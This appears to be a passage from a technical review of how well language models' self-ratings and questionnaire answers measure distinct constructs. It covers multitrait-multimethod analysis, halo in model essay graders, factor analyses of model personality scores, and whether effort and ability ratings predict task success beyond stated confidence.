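Consistency, meaning agreement between answers on repeated runs, correlated at 0.87 with efficiency, but only at 0.15 once correctness was held constant. These correlations come from just 28 combinations of model and question set, which were not fully independent.

Şenol and colleagues originally counted two runs as consistent only if the full text matched, so a model that phrased the same right answer in two ways got a low consistency score. When they compared the extracted answers instead, consistency and correctness correlated at 0.93. The faulty measure had made two closely related scores look more distinct than they were. Partial correlation is undefined when the score being controlled for is the exact complement of one of the others. If C is know and B is one minus know, the numerator and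 denominator of the formula are both zero.

Two scales can measure distinct things even when high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that those with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. They then predicted individual results from either one or two underlying traits per pair of benchmarks. Using two traits instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.062 for pairs that mixed refusal with over-refusal, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks.

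That comparison may exaggerate the difference. A one-trait model of this kind can't represent an inverse relationship. The researchers say they reversed the scores of two other groups of benchmarks for that reason, but they don't mention doing so for this pair. Anyone comparing one-factor and two-factor models of "know" and "uncertainty" needs to reverse the scores for one of the two first.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

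All the know and uncertainty ratings so far come from the same agent, so any quirk in how it rates can affect every correlation. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod table adds a second method. In this invented example, an agent rates its own know, context and impact, and a human reviewer independently rates the same three qualities from a record of the work. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between the two ratings of the same quality are in bold.

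| | Self: know | Self: context | Self: impact | Reviewer: know | Reviewer: context | Reviewer: impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: know | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Self: context | 0.70 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Self: impact | 0.45 | 0.42 | (0.82) | | | |
| Reviewer: know | **0.50** | 0.46 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| Reviewer: context | 0.44 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.55 | (0.75) | |
| Reviewer: impact | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.15 | 0.12 | (0.78) |

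Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a table:

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero.
2. Each should be higher than the other values in its row and column that link the two methods.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method.
4. The qualities should be related in the same pattern throughout the table.

Impact meets the first three rules. The agent's and reviewer's impact ratings correlate at 0.55, which is higher than any correlation between impact and another quality, within or across methods. Context fails the second rule because the agent's context rating correlates more strongly with the reviewer's know rating (0.46) than with the reviewer's context rating (0.42). Know narrowly meets that rule but fails the third, because the correlation between the agent's and reviewer's know ratings (0.50) is lower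 than the correlation between the agent's own know and context ratings (0.70). The fourth rule holds because know and context are always the most closely related pair. On this evidence, the agent's ratings distinguish impact from the other two qualities, but not know from context.

The table also shows a method effect. Know and impact correlate at 0.45 in the agent's own ratings, but only at 0.10 to 0.15 elsewhere. The way the agent rates itself seems to link two qualities that are nearly unrelated in the reviewer's ratings.

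Real tables often look worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study of military leadership in which officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' behaviour. Only one of the 11 qualities had a correlation between the officers' and subordinates' ratings that was higher than every correlation between different qualities across the two groups, and that correlation was only 0.29.

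Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. A second method of measurement therefore needs to be substantially different from the first. Contreras compared 25 models' self-reports on a new questionnaire with their scores on an established personality questionnaire, but the models answered both, so one response habit could affect both sets of scores.

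Low correlations between different qualities mean little unless different measurements of the same quality correlate highly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of inferring psychological traits from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and scores for different traits were about as weakly related. Random numbers would produce the same pattern, so the weak correlations between different traits do little to support the paper's interpretation that neither method confuses distinct constructs.

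Noise complicates these comparisons, because a quality with unreliable ratings can fail a rule it would otherwise meet. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend using several questions for each combination of quality and method, estimating the noise-free correlations by confirmatory factor analysis, and then testing the rules statistically. They offer this as a complement to models that estimate separate factors for qualities and methods. The fullest of those models often fails to reach a solution or gives impossible results such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. They demonstrated their approach with data from 18,047 students. A study of self-ratings with a few hundred tasks could follow the same steps, but its tests would be much less precise.

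### Halo and the essay-grading audit

The invented agent's know and impact ratings may be correlated because of a halo effect, in which a general impression that the job went well raises both. But the real qualities can also be correlated, so an analyst has to estimate that correlation and check whether the ratings are correlated more strongly.

Sunkavalli (2026) tried this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit of 12 models as essay graders. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on the exam's five official competencies. They graded students' work rather than their own, but giving several scores in one reply is the same kind of task as filling in a self-rating scale.

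A model's scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli doesn't count this as halo, because good writers tend to do well on several competencies at once. He instead fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. Residual halo is the average correlation between competencies after these predictions are subtracted from the scores. It averaged 0.26 across the 12 models, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

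Whether 0.26 is a lot depends on the comparison with people. The preregistered analysis used trained human raters of two sets of English essays, and a later check had models grade those same essays on the same traits:

| Essays | Residual halo in models | Residual halo in trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered: Portuguese for models, English for people | average 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set, 0.26 on the other |
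| Later check: first English set for both | median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Later check: second English set for both | median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the preregistered comparison, the models exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.15 by just over the required margin of 0.10. In the later check, no model showed more halo on either set than whichever of the two human raters showed more. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people, and considers the question unresolved until someone runs a preregistered comparison on the same essays.

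The human figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although the raters and their scores were the same. A likely reason is that the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from everyone who graded it, and in the later check 11 models outnumbered two people. If a human rated an essay higher overall than the models did, all of that rater's scores for it would be higher than predicted, and the excess would count as halo even if the human was right. Residual halo therefore measures a rater's overall disagreement with the panel as well as any failure to separate the qualities.

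Better evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops in five of the six models. Some of that drop could come from run-to-run variation in how high a model scores overall, which affects all five scores when the model gives them together. Either way, about half of this leftover correlation depended on asking for the scores at the same time.

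In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) also found that model judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria collapsed towards a single factor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used judging one criterion at a time as its main method, to avoid halo. An experimenter can check self-ratings for halo by collecting them in separate conversations and recalculating the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. If the ratio drops from 0.92 to 0.60, much of the overlap came from giving the ratings together. If it stays at 0.92, the agent may be forming the same judgement afresh in each conversation and basing its ratings on it, or the qualities may really occur together on those tasks.

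## What factor analyses of model self-ratings have found

Most factor analyses of language models' answers use personality questionnaires, which ask what the respondent is like in general. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer the closest evidence on scales like Empirica's, because their seven ratings are about a task the model has just attempted.

### Seven task ratings, two factors at most

They analysed each of their twelve models separately, using questions from all 38 tasks as the cases. Parallel analysis set the number of factors, and the rotation allowed the factors to correlate. Most models had two. Ability, confidence, understanding and effort loaded on a competence factor, while pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance loaded on an affective one. Several models had only one factor, and in the smallest of them effort no longer ran in the opposite direction to the other ratings.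 These were the clearest examples of each pattern:

| Pattern | Models |
|---|---|
| Two factors, competence and affect | GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B Instruct |
| One factor, with effort reversed | Qwen3 30B Reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B |
| One factor, with effort not reversed | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B Instruct, Qwen3 4B Reasoning |

Size can't be the only cause, because the two Qwen3 30B models are equally large and differ in their post-training.

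Even in the models with the clearest structure, the ratings of ability, confidence, understanding and effort all load on one factor. When such a model rates its ability higher on one question than on another, its confidence and understanding ratings also tend to be higher, and its effort rating tends to be lower. An operator who treats the four ratings as separate findings is therefore counting some of the same evidence four times.

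However, the analysis could not have found seven separate dimensions, because exploratory factor analysis can estimate at most three factors from seven ratings. A factor also normally needs two or three ratings to be detected. Effort had only one question, so the analysis would have treated any variation specific to effort as noise. The result is good evidence that the four competence ratings overlap, but weak evidence that they measure nothing beyond what they share.

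The mix of tasks also makes a broad factor more likely. On the easier tasks, average accuracy ranged from 4% for the pronunciation of Japanese characters to 94% for recognising intentions. A model that recognised only the type of task could give low ability and confidence ratings to the first and high ratings to the second. Subtracting each task's average rating first would show whether the four ratings still move together among questions of the same type.

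The split between competence and affect could also arise because the model uses two kinds of rating scale differently. In the prompt, all three affective scales run from bad to good, such as from highly unpleasant to highly pleasant, so a neutral answer falls in the middle. The competence scales run from little or none to a great deal. The version with verbal answers used one scale for all seven questions, so a factor analysis of those answers could test this explanation.

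In the smallest models, all seven ratings rose and fell together, as they would if the model's preference for high numbers varied from one reply to the next. Alternatively, these models might treat effort as a virtue, so that a high rating means trying hard. Effort is the only reversed question on the scale, so no other question can help separate these explanations. In Qwen3 30B Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B, effort ratings still moved in the opposite direction to the other six. A preference for high numbers can't explain that, but a single overall view of how the task went could.

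The ratings suggest that most models use the words in roughly the way appraisal theory predicts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that most models represent the concepts coherently. A model could use the words this way because it learned from ordinary text that people who feel able also tend to feel confident.

### Personality traits that merge

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models from 49 families a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had first assessed five candidate questionnaires for content validity, meaning whether the questions suit what they are supposed to measure. Questions adapted for language models could reach adequate content validity, but the original human versions did not.

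Four of the five traits were effectively one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Any two of the four therefore share about 85% or more of their variation, and they fail both of the usual cut-offs for distinct dimensions. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

Models may still answer differently despite that 3%. If the figure refers to single answers, averaging across questions would make the differences easier to detect. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.03 rises to about 0.27 with 12 questions and 0.76 with 100. The percentage also depends on what else varies in the data. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that model identity explained a substantial share of the variation in its scores. Still, if models barely differ on a questionnaire, there is little variation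 from which five traits could emerge.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have had no post-training, with their tuned versions. Tuning seemed to shift scores towards socially desirable traits. If it shifted some models further than others, scores on those traits would rise together across models. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could have a similar effect, and Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models on another Big Five questionnaire to such a habit.

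### Four hundred runs of one model

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* compares the answers of 365 people in the United Kingdom on two questionnaires with those of three old GPT models, each run about 400 times. One questionnaire has 60 questions on six ordinary traits, including honesty-humility, and the other has 42 questions on four dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty.

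On the ordinary traits, people's answers roughly reproduced the expected structure, though with a mediocre confirmatory fit, while the models' answers did not reproduce it. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions on every run, which ruled out a factor analysis. For GPT-3.5, the confirmatory model produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. Exploratory analysis gave mostly arbitrary factors. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, which suggests that it reflected the questions' wording rather than a trait. Holding the temperature fixed did not produce a sensible structure either.

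Averaging the answers on each scale would have hidden the problem. In people, honesty-humility correlated with the dark traits at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker, at −0.22 to −0.24, but they were negative, as expected, so a researcher who checked only these correlations might have accepted both questionnaires as valid for GPT-4.

The design limits what can be concluded from the failure. If all 400 runs count as one respondent, a perfectly stable trait would produce no variation to analyse. The researchers argue that the correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits should still match those in people, but they need not, because correlations within one respondent can differ from those across respondents. The study is better evidence against treating reruns of a model as a sample of people than against stable differences between models.

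### One large component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, asking each question in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for components among the 45 scores. The largest component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and the next for 12.0%. With random scores, the largest would account for roughly 8%.

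The method makes this component look more dominant than it is in the individual answers. Each questionnaire's score came from its own main factor, which removed any second dimension within the questionnaire before the comparison. When Plisiecki and colleagues analysed 1,308 questions individually in the follow-up, the largest component accounted for 19.2% of the variation and the next for 8.4%. Noise in single answers explains some of the drop in the largest component's share.

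To find out what the component reflects, the researchers had three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rate 300 of the questions on six properties. They could compare 289 of these questions with the component. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with statements about inner life, such as feelings, and less with socially desirable statements. With the other properties held constant, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for desirability. Together, the six properties explained 22% of the variation in how closely questions followed the component, so neither inner-life content nor desirability describes it fully.

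Models from the same developer sometimes scored far apart on this component. Scores ranged from −10.3 (GPT-5.4 Pro) to 8.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5. The researchers suspect that post-training produces the component, but their data can't show whether it does.

### The case for two constructs

The follow-up makes the best case that models' self-descriptions have more than one stable dimension. When Plisiecki and colleagues reanalysed the earlier answers, the main component looked like a mixture of two constructs. They built the 48-question Pinocchio Inventory to test this, with 24 questions for each construct:

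- The distress scale (A in the paper) covers claims that developers train assistants to avoid, such as feeling overwhelmed, losing control, being lazy or wanting power.
- The warmth scale (B in the paper) covers claims that fit a friendly assistant, such as enjoying small things, liking people, getting absorbed in stories and finding life meaningful.

The researchers gave 41 of the original models three forms of the questions that shared no sentences. Scores for the same construct correlated at 0.84 across forms, and scores for different constructs at 0.27. Dividing 0.27 by 0.84 corrects for the imperfect agreement between forms and gives 0.32, far below the cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90, so quirks of particular sentences can't explain the results. Scores on the original questions also correlated at 0.93 with scores from eight months earlier.

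The test was not fully independent, though, because the same models had suggested the two constructs. The researchers had also picked the original questions because they tracked one construct and not the other. The form they wrote from definitions alone was a harder test, and in it 83% of the distress questions but only 54% of the warmth questions loaded on the intended factor.

The second stage used 206 models with downloadable weights, and 183 gave enough usable answers. Two factors fitted the data only slightly better than one, with a comparative fit index of 0.90 against 0.87. The two factors correlated at 0.83, which barely passes the stricter cut-off, but the scale scores correlated at only 0.36. Reverse-worded questions may explain the difference. They cancel part of any habit of agreeing in the scale scores, but most of the question groups in the factor model were worded in one direction.

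Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the remaining overlap to this habit. When they held an index of agreement constant, the correlation between the scores fell from 0.36 to 0.03. The index uses two pairs of opposed statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". A model that readily claims all kinds of feelings might agree with both, so the correction could remove some real overlap along with the habit's effect. The researchers also caution that an index of four statements can't fully correct for the habit.

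### Tracing the constructs to training

In the two-process theory, the constructs result from two effects of post-training. "Persona installation" gives a model a warm and engaged way of describing itself. "Attribution gating" suppresses claims to unsafe experiences, although the model still makes them when it answers as an imagined person.

The evidence for persona installation comes from 67 models that the researchers tested before and after post-training. Warmth scores rose in 62 of them, and the average change was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was positive for all 11 organisations. Distress scores changed by only 0.04 on average, but some models' scores rose or fell substantially. One Qwen model dropped from 0.47 to 0.08.

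The two constructs also seemed to separate during post-training. Among the 82 base models, a single general factor covered both. But base models were hard to measure. Their median scores were 0.43 for distress and 0.47 for warmth, close to the 0.50 that random answers would average. The software also restricted them to numbers on the scale, while post-trained models could reply freely or refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and answer format.

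The constructs also did not separate equally well in all post-trained models. The two scores correlated at 0.13 among 69 models that the researchers ran with their own chat formats, but at 0.63 among 32 models accessed through a hosted service. The researchers attributed the higher correlation to the make-up of the hosted group, which consisted mainly of very large models. Even so, that correlation means the inventory may separate the constructs poorly in models that many people use.

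The main evidence for attribution gating comes from changing the prompt. Among the quarter of the 41 models with the lowest distress scores, average agreement with distress statements was 0.19 when the models answered as themselves and 0.47 when they answered as a typical person. In the highest quarter, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. The low-scoring models can evidently agree with distress statements, but that doesn't show that training suppressed this agreement, because "no" is sometimes the accurate answer. For example, one statement is about a pounding heart, which a language model doesn't have.

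Among post-trained models, larger ones also had lower distress scores, with a correlation of −0.42, whereas size made little difference among base models. This fits the idea that developers set stricter limits for their most capable models. But the researchers had not predicted the pattern and say it needs confirmation in new models.

The earlier finding about inner life and desirability suggests another way to describe the same data. Distress statements mostly claim undesirable experiences and warmth statements mostly claim desirable ones, so one dimension could be the tendency to claim experiences at all and the other the tendency to give desirable answers. The two descriptions are rotations of each other, so factor analysis gives no reason to prefer either. The training comparison gives some reason to prefer distress and warmth, because post-training usually raises one and has no consistent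 effect on the other.

### A favourable result from a planted answer

*AI Psychometrics* reaches a much more favourable conclusion about human questionnaires. It uses 13 questions about how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. The researchers ran the survey 500 times on each of four models and compared the results with answers from 248 people. In three of the models, each group of questions had a reliability of 0.79 or more. The fourth, Llama 2, had a reliability of only 0.41 for buying intentions. All four models passed the lenient Fornell–Larcker test of distinctness.

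The variation behind these results is artificial. When the researchers asked the questions normally, the models gave nearly the same answers each time, even at different temperatures. To vary the answers, the researchers chose one question at random, assigned it a random answer, and showed both to the model before asking the next question. Each later prompt included all the answers so far, and the researchers used the model's most probable answer. Differences between the 500 surveys therefore came from the random first answer and the order of the questions, not from differences in attitude.

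A respondent with no attitudes could pass under this procedure. It could repeat the planted answer for every question on the same topic and, on the other two topics, move only a quarter of the way from the midpoint towards that answer. Across many surveys, and ignoring rounding, questions on the same topic would then correlate at 1 and questions on different topics at 0.5. For comparison, GPT-4o's three constructs correlated at 0.53 to 0.62. The procedure can show that a model recognises which questions are alike, which is part of what the paper means by psychological reasoning, but not that the model has three separate attitudes.

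The models' results also resemble people's less closely than the paper suggests. In people, ease of use (coefficient 0.65) predicted buying intentions much more strongly than usefulness (0.22), whereas usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four models. The paper counts this as agreement because every coefficient is positive and statistically significant.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What varied | Questions | Result |
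|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Tasks within each of 12 models | Seven ratings of a task | One or two factors |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | Big Five questionnaire | Four of five traits merge |
| *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* | About 400 runs of each model | Two human personality questionnaires | No sensible structure |
| Plisiecki and colleagues, shared structure | 50 models | 45 human questionnaires | One dominant component |
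| Plisiecki and colleagues, Pinocchio Inventory | 41 models, then 183 | 48 questions based on models' earlier answers | Two overlapping factors |
| *AI Psychometrics* | 500 planted answers per model | 13 consumer survey questions | Three constructs |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of giving models the same Big Five questionnaire. When the models answered in assigned personas, the average reliabilities of the five traits were 0.79 to 0.86, similar to those for people. When the cases came from a grid of parameter settings instead, GPT-4o mini's answers hardly varied and its reliabilities were about zero. The personas introduced coherent differences into the data, so the high reliabilities are weak evidence of traits that exist without a persona.

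Only Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at variation across tasks within a model, which is the kind that matters for an agent's "know" and "uncertainty" ratings. The distress and warmth scales may distinguish models without helping an operator predict which of an agent's tasks will fail. Likewise, the fact that personality traits merged across 244 models doesn't show that one model's task ratings must merge.

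The source of the questions also matters. Big Five questionnaires come from research on how people differ, while the Pinocchio Inventory draws on questions that different models answered differently. Contreras found five factors using questions written for language models.

A factor analysis of too few models can miss a second dimension. When Plisiecki and colleagues split the original 50 models into random halves, the main component was fairly similar in both, with an average congruence of 0.77. The second component's average congruence was only 0.48, so a study of 25 models could easily have missed it. Adding models helps only if they differ on the qualities being measured, which may be why even 244 models did not yield five personality traits.

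## Testing whether extra ratings predict success better than confidence alone

Someone running an agent may not care whether effort and confidence belong to one factor, as long as asking for both catches more wrong answers, which is a question of incremental validity. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a rating can predict well alone but add almost nothing to another score. On medical questions, Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, but adding it to a score computed from the model's reasoning raised the AUROC by only 0.002. On a set of general knowledge questions, adding Claude's confidence to the same kind of score raised the AUROC by 0.112.

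### Measuring the gain

The analyst needs a set of answers marked right or wrong, with the model's ratings for each. Logistic regression turns the ratings into a probability of success:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence)).

The analyst fits this formula, then fits it again with "+ c × effort" inside the inner brackets. To compare the two, take the probability that each version gave to what actually happened on every answer, and add up the natural logarithms. This total is the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and a number closer to zero means better predictions. Two statistics use it:

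McFadden's pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the ratings / log-likelihood with no ratings)

likelihood-ratio statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with the extra rating − log-likelihood without it).

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and half are correct. With no ratings, the best prediction is that each answer has a 0.5 probability of being correct, which gives a log-likelihood of 1,000 × ln 0.5, or about −693.

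| Ratings used | Log-likelihood | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | −600 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Confidence and effort | −560 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic for effort is 2 × (−560 + 600), or 80. If effort added nothing, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce 80. But with 1,000 answers, even a 0.003 rise in pseudo-R² would be statistically significant, so the size of the gain matters more than its significance.

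Adding a rating never worsens the fit to the data used for fitting, even if the rating is random, so the analyst should measure the gain on other answers. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the answers into five parts, fits the formula on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used five folds for their combined predictions, but they don't mention keeping each task's questions in the same fold. If a task's questions were spread across folds, a flexible method could learn that a certain pattern of seven ratings usually comes from the kanji pronunciation task, which models nearly always fail. Holding out whole tasks avoids rewarding the method for learning this, which wouldn't help it on a new kind of task.

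### What the extra ratings added

The researchers compared confidence with whichever single rating predicted failure best for each model, and with three ways of combining all seven. These are the average changes in AUROC relative to confidence alone, in percentage points:

| In place of confidence alone | Proprietary models, standard tasks | Open models, standard tasks | Proprietary models, hard tasks | Open models, hard tasks |
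|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rating | +10.1 | +8.4 | +6.7 | +8.9 |
| Plain average of all seven | −12.1 | −6.8 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| Random forest | +3.3 | +9.2 | +8.2 | +14.7 |
| Gradient boosting | +5.3 | +10.7 | +10.7 | +16.9 |

Plain averaging did harm because it gave every rating the same weight. A pleasantness rating that varies for reasons unrelated to success can outweigh a confidence rating that moves only between 8 and 10. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees and learn from past results how much weight to give each rating. The comparison unfairly favored these methods, though, because the baseline was a logistic regression on confidence. Giving confidence alone to the same tree methods would show how much of the gain came from the extra ratings. On standard tasks with proprietary models, the trees also gained less than the best single rating, even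 though their inputs included that rating. The trees may have fitted noise, and the best single rating was chosen after the results were known.

Adding one rating at a time to confidence gives the clearest evidence that the extra ratings improve predictions of success. Effort generally helped most, raising pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. For proprietary models, the gains were below 0.05 on standard tasks, but ability added 0.115 for Claude on hard ones. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance each added almost nothing. Adding all six ratings together raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.17.

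Choosing the best rating after seeing the results makes the gains look larger, because the best of seven can never do worse than confidence. Luck explains only a small part of this, since each model answered roughly 3,200 questions at each level of difficulty, and seven equally good ratings would show an apparent gain of about one point. The bigger problem is that an operator has to choose a rating before knowing which one will work.

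A separate analysis by task type suggests roughly how much is lost by using the same rating for every type. Within each model, picking the best rating for each type gained an average of 6.2 points over confidence, while always using effort gained 3.8. When the researchers pooled all the models' answers, the gains were 4.6 and 1.8. Results also varied widely between models. Effort beat confidence by 5 to 12 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash, depending on how the researchers grouped the tasks, but was 2 to 5 points worse for GPT-5.2 mini. An operator should choose the rating using half of the agent's past tasks and measure the gain on the other half.

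### Reasoning and recall

Effort did best on tasks that required reasoning, and confidence or ability did best on tasks that required recall. With all the models pooled, these were the AUROCs:

| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Ability, where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as coding and mathematics | 0.681 | 0.769 | |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | |
| Fast, automatic judgement | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 |
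| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 |

This makes sense if a model either has a fact or doesn't, since strain would then be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. On a long proof, strain could be a sign that something went wrong along the way. Combining all seven ratings by logistic regression also improved on the best single rating by more in mathematical reasoning (5.9 points) than in retrieval (0.8 points).

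The recall results depend on only three tasks, which three language models assigned to the retrieval group by majority vote. In one, models name chemical elements, and they were right 93% of the time on average. Another is a hallucination benchmark on which most of the models with separately reported results scored about 14% to 22%. A rating that only told these tasks apart would already have an AUROC of about 0.7, so part of the best rating's 0.88 in this group may come from recognising the task.

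### Whether the numbers match the success rate

A rating can rank answers well and still be far too optimistic. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), separates the two problems:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is like the expected calibration error described earlier, except that it squares the gap in each bin. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between bins, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate.

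On average across the twelve models, effort ratings had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. On hard tasks, the success rate implied by confidence ratings was too high by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 39 for ability and 13 for effort.

The comparison of optimism is partly arbitrary because the models weren't asked to rate effort as a probability of success. The researchers rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and reversed effort, so an effort rating of 4 out of 10 counts as a 67% chance of success. On hard tasks, ratings near the middle of a scale will look less overconfident whatever they measure. The researchers dismiss the low calibration error of pleasantness and self-esteem for this reason, but the objection also applies to some of effort's advantage.

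Resolution is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the analyst converts ratings into probabilities. On hard tasks, it averaged 0.046 for effort, 0.027 for ability and 0.020 for confidence. An operator with past results can correct consistent overconfidence by mapping each rating to its actual success rate, but this mapping can't distinguish between tasks that received the same rating.

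### Letting the model decline to answer

In another experiment, six models could decline to answer hard questions. In some conditions they first rated their confidence, their expected effort, their ability or all three. The researchers then calculated accuracy on the questions each model chose to answer:

| Model | Forced to answer | Could decline | After rating confidence | After rating effort | After rating all three |
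|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 30B Reasoning | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Claude's accuracy rose by 11 points after it rated effort, partly because it skipped more of the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of which it fails. It declined 67% of them, compared with 36% after rating confidence. Its accuracy on those it still answered was 3.1%, slightly below the 4.1% it scored when forced to answer them all, so the overall gain doesn't show that it became 11 points better at spotting its own errors.

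Based on the published rates for each task, about half of the 11-point rise came from answering fewer questions on tasks that Claude usually fails, and the other half from choosing better which questions to answer within each task. The improvement within tasks was clearest on the hallucination benchmark, where accuracy on answered questions rose from 22% to 50%. Avoiding tasks that Claude usually fails is useful, but a rule that sent all such mathematics questions to a person would do the same without any self-rating.

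Claude also answered fewer questions after rating effort (about 67%) than after rating confidence (about 74%), and a model that declines more questions can usually score higher on the ones it answers. A fairer comparison ranks the questions by the rating given beforehand and averages accuracy over every possible cut-off. On this measure, confidence did better than effort in four of the six models, including Claude (0.517 against 0.490). Asking Claude about effort seems to have made it more willing to decline without improving its ranking of the questions.

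Gemini's effort ratings ranked questions better than its confidence ratings did (0.719 against 0.663), but it declined only about 2% of questions after giving the ratings. An operator could still use the ratings by setting the threshold outside the model, as Empirica's gate does.

### Why a rating on the same factor can still help

Effort shares a factor with confidence in most of the models, so it may seem odd that adding it improves prediction. But a factor summarises only what ratings have in common. Suppose confidence and effort (reversed) correlate at 0.80, and correlate with success at 0.40 and 0.45. Using the ordinary share of variance for simplicity, confidence alone explains 16% of the variation in success. The two together explain

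(0.40² + 0.45² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.207,

or about 21%. A factor analysis would put two ratings this closely related on one factor, and the second would still be worth having.

The extra five points might come from something that effort measures and confidence doesn't. They might also come from two noisy readings of one judgement, as in the earlier example of know and uncertainty, here with reliabilities of 0.71 for confidence and 0.90 for effort. The prediction results don't favour either explanation.

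Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how often controlling for a poorly measured variable misleads researchers. In their example, ice cream sales seem to predict deaths in swimming pools even after the analyst controls for people's ratings of the heat. This happens because the ratings are a poor measure of temperature, so sales still carry information about how hot it was. In simulations with 120 days of data and heat ratings with a reliability of 0.40, this false effect was statistically significant 92% of the time.

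They also examined the argument that two measures must reflect separate constructs if each predicts an outcome after controlling for the other. Suppose both measure the same construct, which correlates with the outcome at 0.5, and each has a reliability of 0.80. With 300 cases, the test wrongly finds two constructs more than 65% of the time. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make the small contribution of a second noisy measure easier to detect. With thousands of answers per model, significant results like those for effort are therefore weak evidence of a separate construct.

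Their remedy is a statistical model that estimates the noise in each measure, which requires several questions per dimension. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's version of extraversion seemed to add to the prediction of many behaviours, but the two almost never made separate contributions once the model allowed for noise. An analyst with only one question per dimension has to assume a range of reliabilities and check whether the conclusion holds across it.

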